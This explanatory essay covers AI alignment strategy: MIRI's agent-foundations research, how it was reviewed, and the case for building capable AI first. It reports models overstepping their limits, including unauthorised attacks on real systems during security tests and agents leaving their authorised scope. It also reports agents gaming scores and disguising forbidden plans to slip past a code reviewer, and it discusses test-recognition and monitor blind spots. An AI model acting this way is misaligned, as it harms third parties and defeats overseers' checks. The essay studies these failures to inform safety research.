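| Shannon's perfect chess player | Limits on search time | In Poe's day, how a machine could choose a move at all | Yes | Search a few moves ahead and score the positions |
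| Checking a successor by exact simulation | Limits on time, and successors stronger than their maker | Very little | Yes, once someone supplies a goal and a model of the world | None for a stronger successor |
| AIXI with a residual term for damage | Limits on time | How the agent should reason about changes to itself | No | None until someone defines the term |
| Logical induction | The need for quick answers | How to give probabilities to unproved statements | Yes | Not yet known |

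Finally, the researcher should explain how to reintroduce the limit on computing power. If the plan is for engineers to approximate the ideal program, the researcher should specify which of its properties the approximation has to keep.

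## What did the research programme built on this method produce, and how was it judged?

MIRI made the longest organised attempt to solve alignment in principle before solving it in practice. For years after its founding in 2000, it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it made technical research its main work.

Soares and Fallenstein set out the agenda in 2014. Its largest part, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design, aimed to describe fully how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and left efficiency for later. If it had succeeded, the result might have looked like AIXI with its known faults repaired. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators produced results on each of the four main topics in this part.

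| Topic | What the theory has to explain | Results |
|---|---|---|
| World models | How an agent can learn about a world that contains its own computer | Reflective oracles |
| Decision theory | How to choose when copies of the agent, or good predictors of it, are part of the situation | Functional decision theory, Löbian cooperation |
| Logical uncertainty | How to give probabilities to statements that would take too long to prove | Logical induction |
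| Vingean reflection | How to trust a more powerful agent without simulating it | A probabilistic theory of truth, a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic |

Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle to agents trusting their successors, turned out to be useful in decision theory. Suppose two programs play a game in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program can read the other's code, and it cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let X be "both programs cooperate." If X has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so X is true. Anyone can prove this from the code, so "if X is provable, then X is true" is provable, and by Löb's theorem X is provable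 too. Both programs therefore cooperate. Neither can find such a proof about a program that always defects, so they defect against it.

Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues published this result in 2014 for programs with unlimited time to look for proofs. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version for programs with limited time. This is a small example of theorists solving a problem without a limit on computation and then solving it with one.

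MIRI did all this on a small budget, spending $1.65 million in 2015, including running costs. Soares, by then its director, said the next year that the team he hoped for, with nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, would cost $3–4 million a year.

### The strategy conversation of 2013

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptics. Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

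In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asks whether MIRI plans to build a friendly AI itself or to publish results for others. Yudkowsky answers that the builders need not be MIRI, but they must have worked with safety in mind from the start. He says he has never had much hope of handing results to an AGI project that is about to destroy the world. Steinhardt thinks there is more of a sliding scale, and says that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a project they can add it.

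They also disagreed about what testing could show. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 draws from a barrel turn up no failure, the next draw is probably safe. But he thought a machine that had become superintelligent, or had rewritten its own code, would be like a new barrel. His example was an AI that makes people happy because that is how it gets them to smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude goal would probably fail at ordinary tasks long before then. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

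MIRI's agenda dealt little with human values, partly because Yudkowsky expected only 10% of the work to go into the rule by which an AI learns what to value. He expected the other 90% to go into designing the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

The summary MIRI (2014) published also covers who should do the research. Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics could formalise a problem from a description in plain English. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else. Karnofsky suggested leaving many of the hardest problems until better AI tools could help, but Yudkowsky doubted there would be time.

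Later developments bear on some of these disagreements. Steinhardt doubted that logical approaches would scale up to human-level AI, and he and Amodei thought a question-answering machine fairly plausible. Developers have since used statistical learning to build language models that answer questions. But the two also expected such a machine's internal state to be not too hard to examine. Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first and partly transparent later, which is closer to what has happened. Steinhardt also said developers had an incentive to find ways for machines to learn goals, and Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would be working on this even 30 years later. That was too pessimistic, since developers now routinely train language models on human judgements of their answers, although this is far from the complete solution he wanted.

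### Open Philanthropy's review

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about a system reasoning about itself. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what another new researcher might contribute.

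Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Steinhardt, Amodei, Christiano and Christopher Olah) read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer.

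Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the theorem prover by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have produced. Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

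There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this verdict. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013, so the review was not a fresh look. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If so, their reaction is little evidence of how much progress MIRI had made, but then MIRI also had no easy way to show its progress to capable outsiders.

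The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up better. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, and their developers did not build them on MIRI's theories.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, partly because it was unsure of its judgement and partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail. According to MIRI (2016), this was still the largest grant it had received.

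A year later, a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further $2,652,500 over two years.

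Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks this was far too little. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that Karnofsky matched his grants to the recipients' prestige. In 2017 MIRI got less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, while OpenAI got $30 million. Ngo thinks MIRI had earned more trust by taking the danger of AGI seriously long before most experts did. But MIRI could be right about the danger and still be wrong about how to prevent it. Dewey had also given reasons for doubting the research that did not depend on prestigious people's opinions of it.

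### Dewey's argument and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, begins with the best case for the research that he and Karnofsky could put together:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
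3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers need such an account before they build advanced AI.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and other existing theories were unsatisfying, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave, and that some mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide the account that designers needed.

His main objection was that he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI had been available for years, and two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. An exact theory might also require too many resources to apply, or lose its guarantees when engineers approximated it. It might even describe a network correctly without helping anyone find out how the network could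 fail. He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%.

Dewey also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought MIRI's style and its distance from universities had put off philosophers, who had mostly ignored its decision theory even though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance. But he doubted that this was the main reason AI researchers didn't support the work, because they had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values.

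Finally, Dewey saw Christiano's proposal as a more promising alternative. It was to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The AI would not need a perfect model of human judgement. Even a rough one would be enough to show that people don't want it to kill them, and that it should ask when it is unsure. If developers had missed something fundamental, Dewey expected at least some of the resulting failures to show up early, in weaker systems, though he accepted that others might appear only in very capable ones.

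Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he thought it about 75% likely that learning from people was the more promising approach. This is higher than the 5% (0.20 × 0.25) that would follow if the theory could help only when learning from people disappointed and the two chances were independent. They are not independent, because trouble with learning from people would make Dewey more hopeful about MIRI's theory. He also gave a lot of weight to disagreement from thoughtful people at MIRI. A 10% chance was enough for him to want some of this work to continue, since hardly anyone else would fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

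Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's version of the case was a decent summary, but he changed the third step. He thought some early design choices that look minor could make a system extremely hard to align later. He did not think that every small mistake would cause a catastrophe, or that AGI code had to be free of bugs. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses that character can read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers still exploit this.

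He also expected failure to look less dramatic than Dewey's summary suggested. A careful team would most likely either fail to build AGI or see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in time. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to deal with it, and he thought understanding it would help with many kinds of failure. He said AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers were already using.

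Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. Solomonoff's method and logical induction, for example, have reliability problems much like those of trained networks.

### Four reasons to do the research

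Soares and Dewey were partly arguing about different things. Dewey mainly objected to a complete theory that designers could apply to a machine, while Soares mostly hoped that understanding would help in a general way. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found this confusion throughout the debate and distinguished four arguments for the research.

| Case | What the research has to achieve | Objections |
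|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Teach people something useful about AI safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than alignment (Wei Dai) |
| Deconfusion | Make people less confused about agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Other research also does this (Ngo); an inexact theory is too far removed from real systems (Shah) |
| Precise specification | Provide a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AGI that its designers understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory (Christiano, Shah); it may be too costly to use (Dewey) |
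| Prediction | Provide a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will behave | The same objections as for precise specification |

Only the last three cases imply that the work should be the top priority, because they rest on the claim that alignment is hopeless without it. All three therefore depend on machine learning researchers being unlikely to make AI safe in some other way. Dewey's hopes for learning from people count against all three, while his doubts about axioms apply mainly to the last two. Open Philanthropy's warning about deep learning applies most strongly to the case for precise specification, since a method for building an agent is little use to a developer who has already built one another way.

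Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that MIRI's theories could help with AGI only indirectly, by first improving people's understanding of machine learning. Physicists can rely on long chains of reasoning because their theories are exact, but Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for this. Yudkowsky had a partial answer. In 2016 he wrote that only something very simple, perhaps three paragraphs long, would probably carry over to a real AI. This also makes Dewey's worry about cost less serious, though researchers would still have to work out what those paragraphs should say.

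MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Abram Demski, one of its researchers, also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, although John Wentworth, who worked elsewhere, said it was his goal. Prediction is the most ambitious of the four because the theory has to cover every agent, including those not designed with it in mind. It is also the most useful now that developers train networks they don't understand.

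In 2017 Jessica Taylor gave a more specific reason for the research. She distinguished between reasoning that designers write and understand, at the top level of a system, and reasoning that arises somewhere inside it through search or training because it is useful. Evolution, for example, does not plan, but it produced people who do, and who often have goals other than having as many children as possible. In Taylor's version of MIRI's argument, the first very powerful AIs will need to plan well, and if nobody knows how to write good planning at the top level, training will produce it inside the system, along with a goal that the designers did not choose.

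Developers have since taken the route that worried Taylor, training networks that can plan without anyone having programmed the planning. The last step of her argument is doubtful, because a goal that arises in training may still be close to what the developers wanted. Dewey's alternative was meant to address the same problem by having people train the system on how it reasons as well as on its results. Taylor's argument is therefore a good reason to care about where a system's reasoning comes from, but it does not show that only MIRI's kind of theory can help.

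### Who carries on the work

In 2016, while Open Philanthropy was still reviewing it, MIRI added an agenda on machine learning. In 2017 it started another line of research, much of which it kept private. In 2020 it announced that it was moving away from the 2017 research after disappointing progress. Demski and Scott Garrabrant had restated the original programme in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls this agenda highly speculative because it requires breakthroughs on very old puzzles, such as self-reference, before it makes AI easier to control.

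*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) made policy MIRI's first priority and public communication its second. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It would still do some alignment research, but had become less hopeful that this research would succeed in time unless policy delayed AI. A reader asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. The agent foundations team left MIRI the same year.

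Small groups and individuals continue to develop the theory elsewhere. This research includes 2025 results by Demski and his co-authors, by Wyeth and Hutter, and by Appel and Kosoy, as well as 2026 work on reflective oracles. It has made progress on the problems in the 2014 agenda, but has not produced an aligned design, even one that assumes unlimited computing power. Ngo says that research on aligning existing kinds of AI has received far more attention, talent and money.

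Readers of Ngo's essay disagreed about how much the theory had achieved. He reports that a logic professor called one early result, the probabilistic theory of truth, groundbreaking. Christiano and his co-authors wrote it up in 2013. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language as rich as arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano's group showed that such a language can come as close as one likes to doing so if it uses probabilities. But one commenter, who says the paper on Löbian cooperation credits him with its main result, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AIs companies are developing now. He works on agent foundations because he enjoys the mathematics.

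Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands always looks messy. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but some subjects really are messy, and Ngo concedes that the search for such theories has not succeeded in every field.

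MIRI's supporters can fairly say that only a few people have tried, with a tiny fraction of the money that companies have spent on deep learning. They also seem to have set no deadline for the theory to succeed, since neither the summary of the 2013 conversation nor Soares's reply to Dewey gives one. Open Philanthropy, however, said in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The praise for logical induction strengthened that case somewhat, and the grants grew.

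The programme had no deadline to miss, but its work could still come too late to be useful. MIRI's record is good evidence that a team of its size could not finish the theory before capable AI arrived, but much weaker evidence about what a larger team could have done. The use Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013 also remains untested, because the companies that built today's most capable systems did not start from a theory of this kind.

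## What speaks for building capable AI first and aligning it afterwards?

Companies built today's most capable AI systems without a theory of how to align them, so people can now test part of the case for building first. The case has four main arguments. Researchers can see which problems occur in running systems. Developers can make weak systems safe and carry their methods over to stronger ones. Theorists who start too early may design for a kind of machine that nobody builds. And a capable AI could do much of the alignment research itself.

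### What running systems reveal

Building AI first lets developers observe how a system goes wrong instead of having to guess from theory. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems on four occasions during security tests. Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

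Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found them reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. Neither fault was a main topic of MIRI's 2014 agenda, and a theory of ideal reasoning leaves out biased reasoning by definition.

Seeing a failure doesn't immediately explain it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its test and changed the evidence it saw. As they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote more about possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made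 strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It also searched the training for a single cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one.

Even so, the researchers learned things that nobody could have learned by thinking about AIXI. They could also try adding more alignment exercises to the training as a remedy, and biased reasoning then became less common on a separate test.

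The failures behind this lesson harmed other organisations, whose systems were attacked. Developers can learn from failures only if the failures stay small enough, and Soares worried about ones that would not. These did stay small, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, hid what they had done or worked with other agents.

### From weak systems to strong ones

When Cannell suggested in 2015 that developers test safety on a population of childlike AIs, Eli Sennesh objected that a guarantee for a system with few resources has to remain strong when the system gets more. Cannell replied that developers could show this by experiment, checking that the AIs stayed benevolent as they grew in number, speed and knowledge. He thought nobody could do better where formal analysis fails, and asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations.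 But he granted that nobody could experiment on AGI yet and that time for experiments might be short. Theory would therefore be useful, he said, if it could guide practice.

There is now some evidence that safety methods can carry over to larger systems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described methods for training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

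A 4.7-fold increase in model size is a modest step. Going from 2 billion parameters to about a trillion takes four of them. If a method kept 90% of its effect at each step, about 66% would be left after all four. But the losses might be uneven. A method could work for three steps and fail at the fourth because the larger model can do something the smaller ones couldn't, such as recognise a test.

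Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, align a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models scored almost the same on a capabilities index (156 and 158). Sonnet had also been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

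People may one day have to supervise machines smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses this problem, which can be studied by having a weak model stand in for people and supervise a stronger one. Anthropic had AI agents look for better methods of supervision and reports that they outperformed human researchers. In such an experiment, the researchers can measure what the weak supervisor missed because they know more than it does, but nobody could do so with a machine that knew more than everyone.

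The main objection to Cannell's plan is that a machine may behave differently once it can tell that people are testing it. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and does no harm in those, but does harm in half of the situations it takes to be real. Its developers will see harm in 5% of tests, although the rate in real use is 50%.

In the Mythos 5 incident the problem was almost the reverse, since the model did harm while writing that nothing around it was real. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In a simulated exercise with similar features that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might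 therefore treat real systems better than the 30% suggests, or they might explain away evidence that a system is real, as Mythos 5 did. Another simulation can't easily show which of these they would do.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed such serious misalignment. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one and expects that other gaps remain. When it tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents, its newest live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the behaviour as causing no real harm.

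OpenAI had similar trouble in July, when its agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This partly supports Cannell, because testing revealed the problem before the public release. But OpenAI's experience with earlier models had not been enough to make the next one reliable.

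Cannell's plan also requires that people can withdraw a bad design. In all these cases, developers could switch the system off and retrain it, so the cases are weak evidence about a system that people can no longer correct. Developers can't safely create such a system to see what it does. They could try to make it appear to a model that nobody could correct it, but they would again have to know whether the model had detected the test.

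### A theory for the wrong kind of machine

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares claimed that the problems MIRI had chosen would be useful to solve whatever the first AGI looked like. MIRI specialised only in assuming that people would write the first smarter-than-human AI as new software instead of copying a human brain. Soares expected any highly reliable system to need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety and transparency, but he thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software.

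Cannell pressed him on this in the discussion of MIRI's essay. Cannell argued that if the brain uses its resources efficiently, AGI will probably take the form of artificial brains. He asked whether MIRI's theory would give guarantees for those too, or only for particular types of machine. He also thought that people who assume unlimited computing power avoid asking what an efficient design would look like, and so miss the best clue to what kind of system they will have to align.

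The best-known version of the argument is Paul Christiano's 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment". He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that developers build with roughly the methods they already have, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If that is plausible, researchers already know a good deal about the system they may have to align, and they can't excuse themselves from working on it by saying that nobody knows what AGI will look like.

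Christiano's guess about the machine has been good so far, since the most capable systems of 2026 are large trained networks. Dewey's doubt that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI also looks sensible.

But Christiano wanted people to work out how to align prosaic AGI before anyone finished building it, and he did not expect building it to make the alignment problem much easier. His essay is therefore not an argument for putting capability first. He was recommending that researchers work on alignment without assuming unlimited computing power.

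Practical safety work can also be wasted if it is designed for the wrong kind of AI. In the 1980s, an engineer might have made an expert system safer by checking each of its hand-written rules, but that skill is of little use with a neural network, which has no such rules. If developers replace today's networks with something very different, some of today's safety methods will be of little use too.

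How much of a theory remains useful depends on what it assumes about the machine. The difficulty of inferring Anna's wishes from what she drinks applies to any machine that has only her behaviour to go on, including a language model. Löb's theorem is mostly an obstacle for machines that act on proofs, and nobody has built a very capable one. Theorists who want to avoid wasted work can ask whether their problem comes from the task or from the kind of machine they have imagined.

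### Handing alignment research to AI

Soares expected people to eventually delegate many technical problems to machines. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with minimal human help, retrains language models to reduce safety failures such as telling users what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues later compared such agents with people.

They chose ten failures, including deception, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The agents were not allowed to use test questions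 as training data or to copy answers from a stronger model.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has achieved (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 75%, of the possible improvement. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 75% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would score 0 overall, though its ordinary average would be 50%. This stopped the agents from doing well by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

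For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. In simulated conversations with an auditing program, the chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. In another experiment, agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find a method that worked elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures.

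| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28, with 2.5 years in technical AI safety on average | Five agents for each failure |
| Methods | 30 ideas across seven failures | Roughly 150 scored methods for each failure |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Could revise a method after seeing its score | No | Yes |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4 per agent |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%. But on three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and passed a check on the model's general abilities, so the human ideas were easy to beat there.

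The agents also had many more chances to be lucky. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 2 points. The highest of the 150 scores will then be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas.

In a fairer experiment, they started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start on problems of this kind.

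The methods behind these improvements probably also weakened some of the models' abilities. Anthropic's summary says that the methods did not degrade capabilities, but the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

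Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In 10, an agent made training data that copied the format of a test, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed its code. Some cases belong in more than one group. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

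Soares's filter for problems that people can't safely delegate targets this weakness. Chen and colleagues largely avoid the difficulty by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge. There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed, and other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on those would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

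The filter doesn't rule out delegating to an untrusted machine when people can check its answer. Weaver's proposal for the Löbian obstacle depended on this kind of checking. The unbounded version of alignment is a mathematical problem, or people hope to make it one, so it might seem ideal to delegate to an AI that can write proofs.

### What the new mathematical systems can do

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written, grouped into 372 families of results from algebra to theoretical computer science. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error spoiled an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)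 adds that OpenAI revised fourteen others.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from these figures, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough and has not released the failures. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI also did not publish the prompts, and the group of mathematicians that advised it on the release has not endorsed the findings.

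About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean version.

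OpenAI made further claims on 26 October, publishing what it said were a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, can be made mathematically rigorous. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding this 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it.

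If most of these results are right, AI can now answer questions that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades. That makes building capable AI first look better than it did in 2015, when asking an AI to prove a hard theorem about ideal agents wasn't an option. Several questions from agent foundations are precise enough, or nearly precise enough, to give to an AI.

| Open question | How precisely have people stated it? | What an AI could contribute |
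|---|---|---|
| Can one fast program recognise, with short advice, every circuit that avoids certain outputs for a reason? | As an exact conjecture | A proof or disproof |
| Would joint AIXI ever choose the actions that stop it from learning? | Exactly, once someone fixes the universal machine | A proof or an example of failure |
| Do all accurate but dangerous hypotheses in BoMAI need extra memory? | As an assumption that still needs a specified world and machine | Simple worlds in which it fails |
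| Where in an unfamiliar model of the world is the diamond? | Not precisely | Candidate definitions |
| What does a person want, given everything they do? | Not without assumptions about human error | Candidate assumptions |

The first three questions are worth answering, but someone could answer them all without having an aligned design. For the last two, people would first have to decide what a correct answer is.

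### Proving a theorem and choosing one

A proof checker such as Lean checks only the statement it is given. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that never causes more than ten harms a year, and defines a harm as a complaint that reaches the company's office. A program that cuts the office's telephone line could meet this requirement, and Lean would accept a correct proof that it does.

Mathematicians had to consider this danger with an earlier OpenAI result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution and specified what would count as one, but people still had to check that the Lean statements matched those criteria. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that, as of 20 September, its author could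 find no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed this.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose someone wants to show that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The chatbot was supposed to write the same argument in Lean. Instead it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean accepts the new proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

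They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the written proof is meant to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't say whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

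Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. A hypercomputer that could only decide whether programs halt would therefore not be enough. The result is about all possible texts, so people may still be able to agree on what a particular definition means. But asking an AI to formalise "acts in human interests" would mean starting from something much vaguer than a mathematics paper.

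Perhaps a capable AI could also help to find the right statement. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself generated some of the questions in the October manuscripts. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of these questions, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already find new statements worth proving. Choosing a definition of human interests is a different skill, though, because a definition can lead to beautiful theorems and still be wrong about people.

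If the aim is deconfusion, as MIRI's staff mostly argued, people must also be able to learn from an AI's answer. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others were more positive, and Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era. An unreadable proof can still establish a theorem, but people can't learn from it why a design is safe or which of its assumptions might fail in a real machine.

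The most promising approach would be for the AI to write the proofs and for people to take responsibility for the definitions. A definition may fit on a page even when the proof takes a thousand, so people can examine it much more closely. They could also ask the AI to look for flaws in it, such as a harmful program that satisfies it, just as cutting the telephone line did in the example above. People can check such a program without trusting the AI. If the AI reports no flaws, they have to judge whether the definition is good, the AI missed a flaw, or the AI hid one. That takes some understanding of alignment that doesn't come from the AI.

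## Which order makes an unaligned AGI less likely to arrive first?

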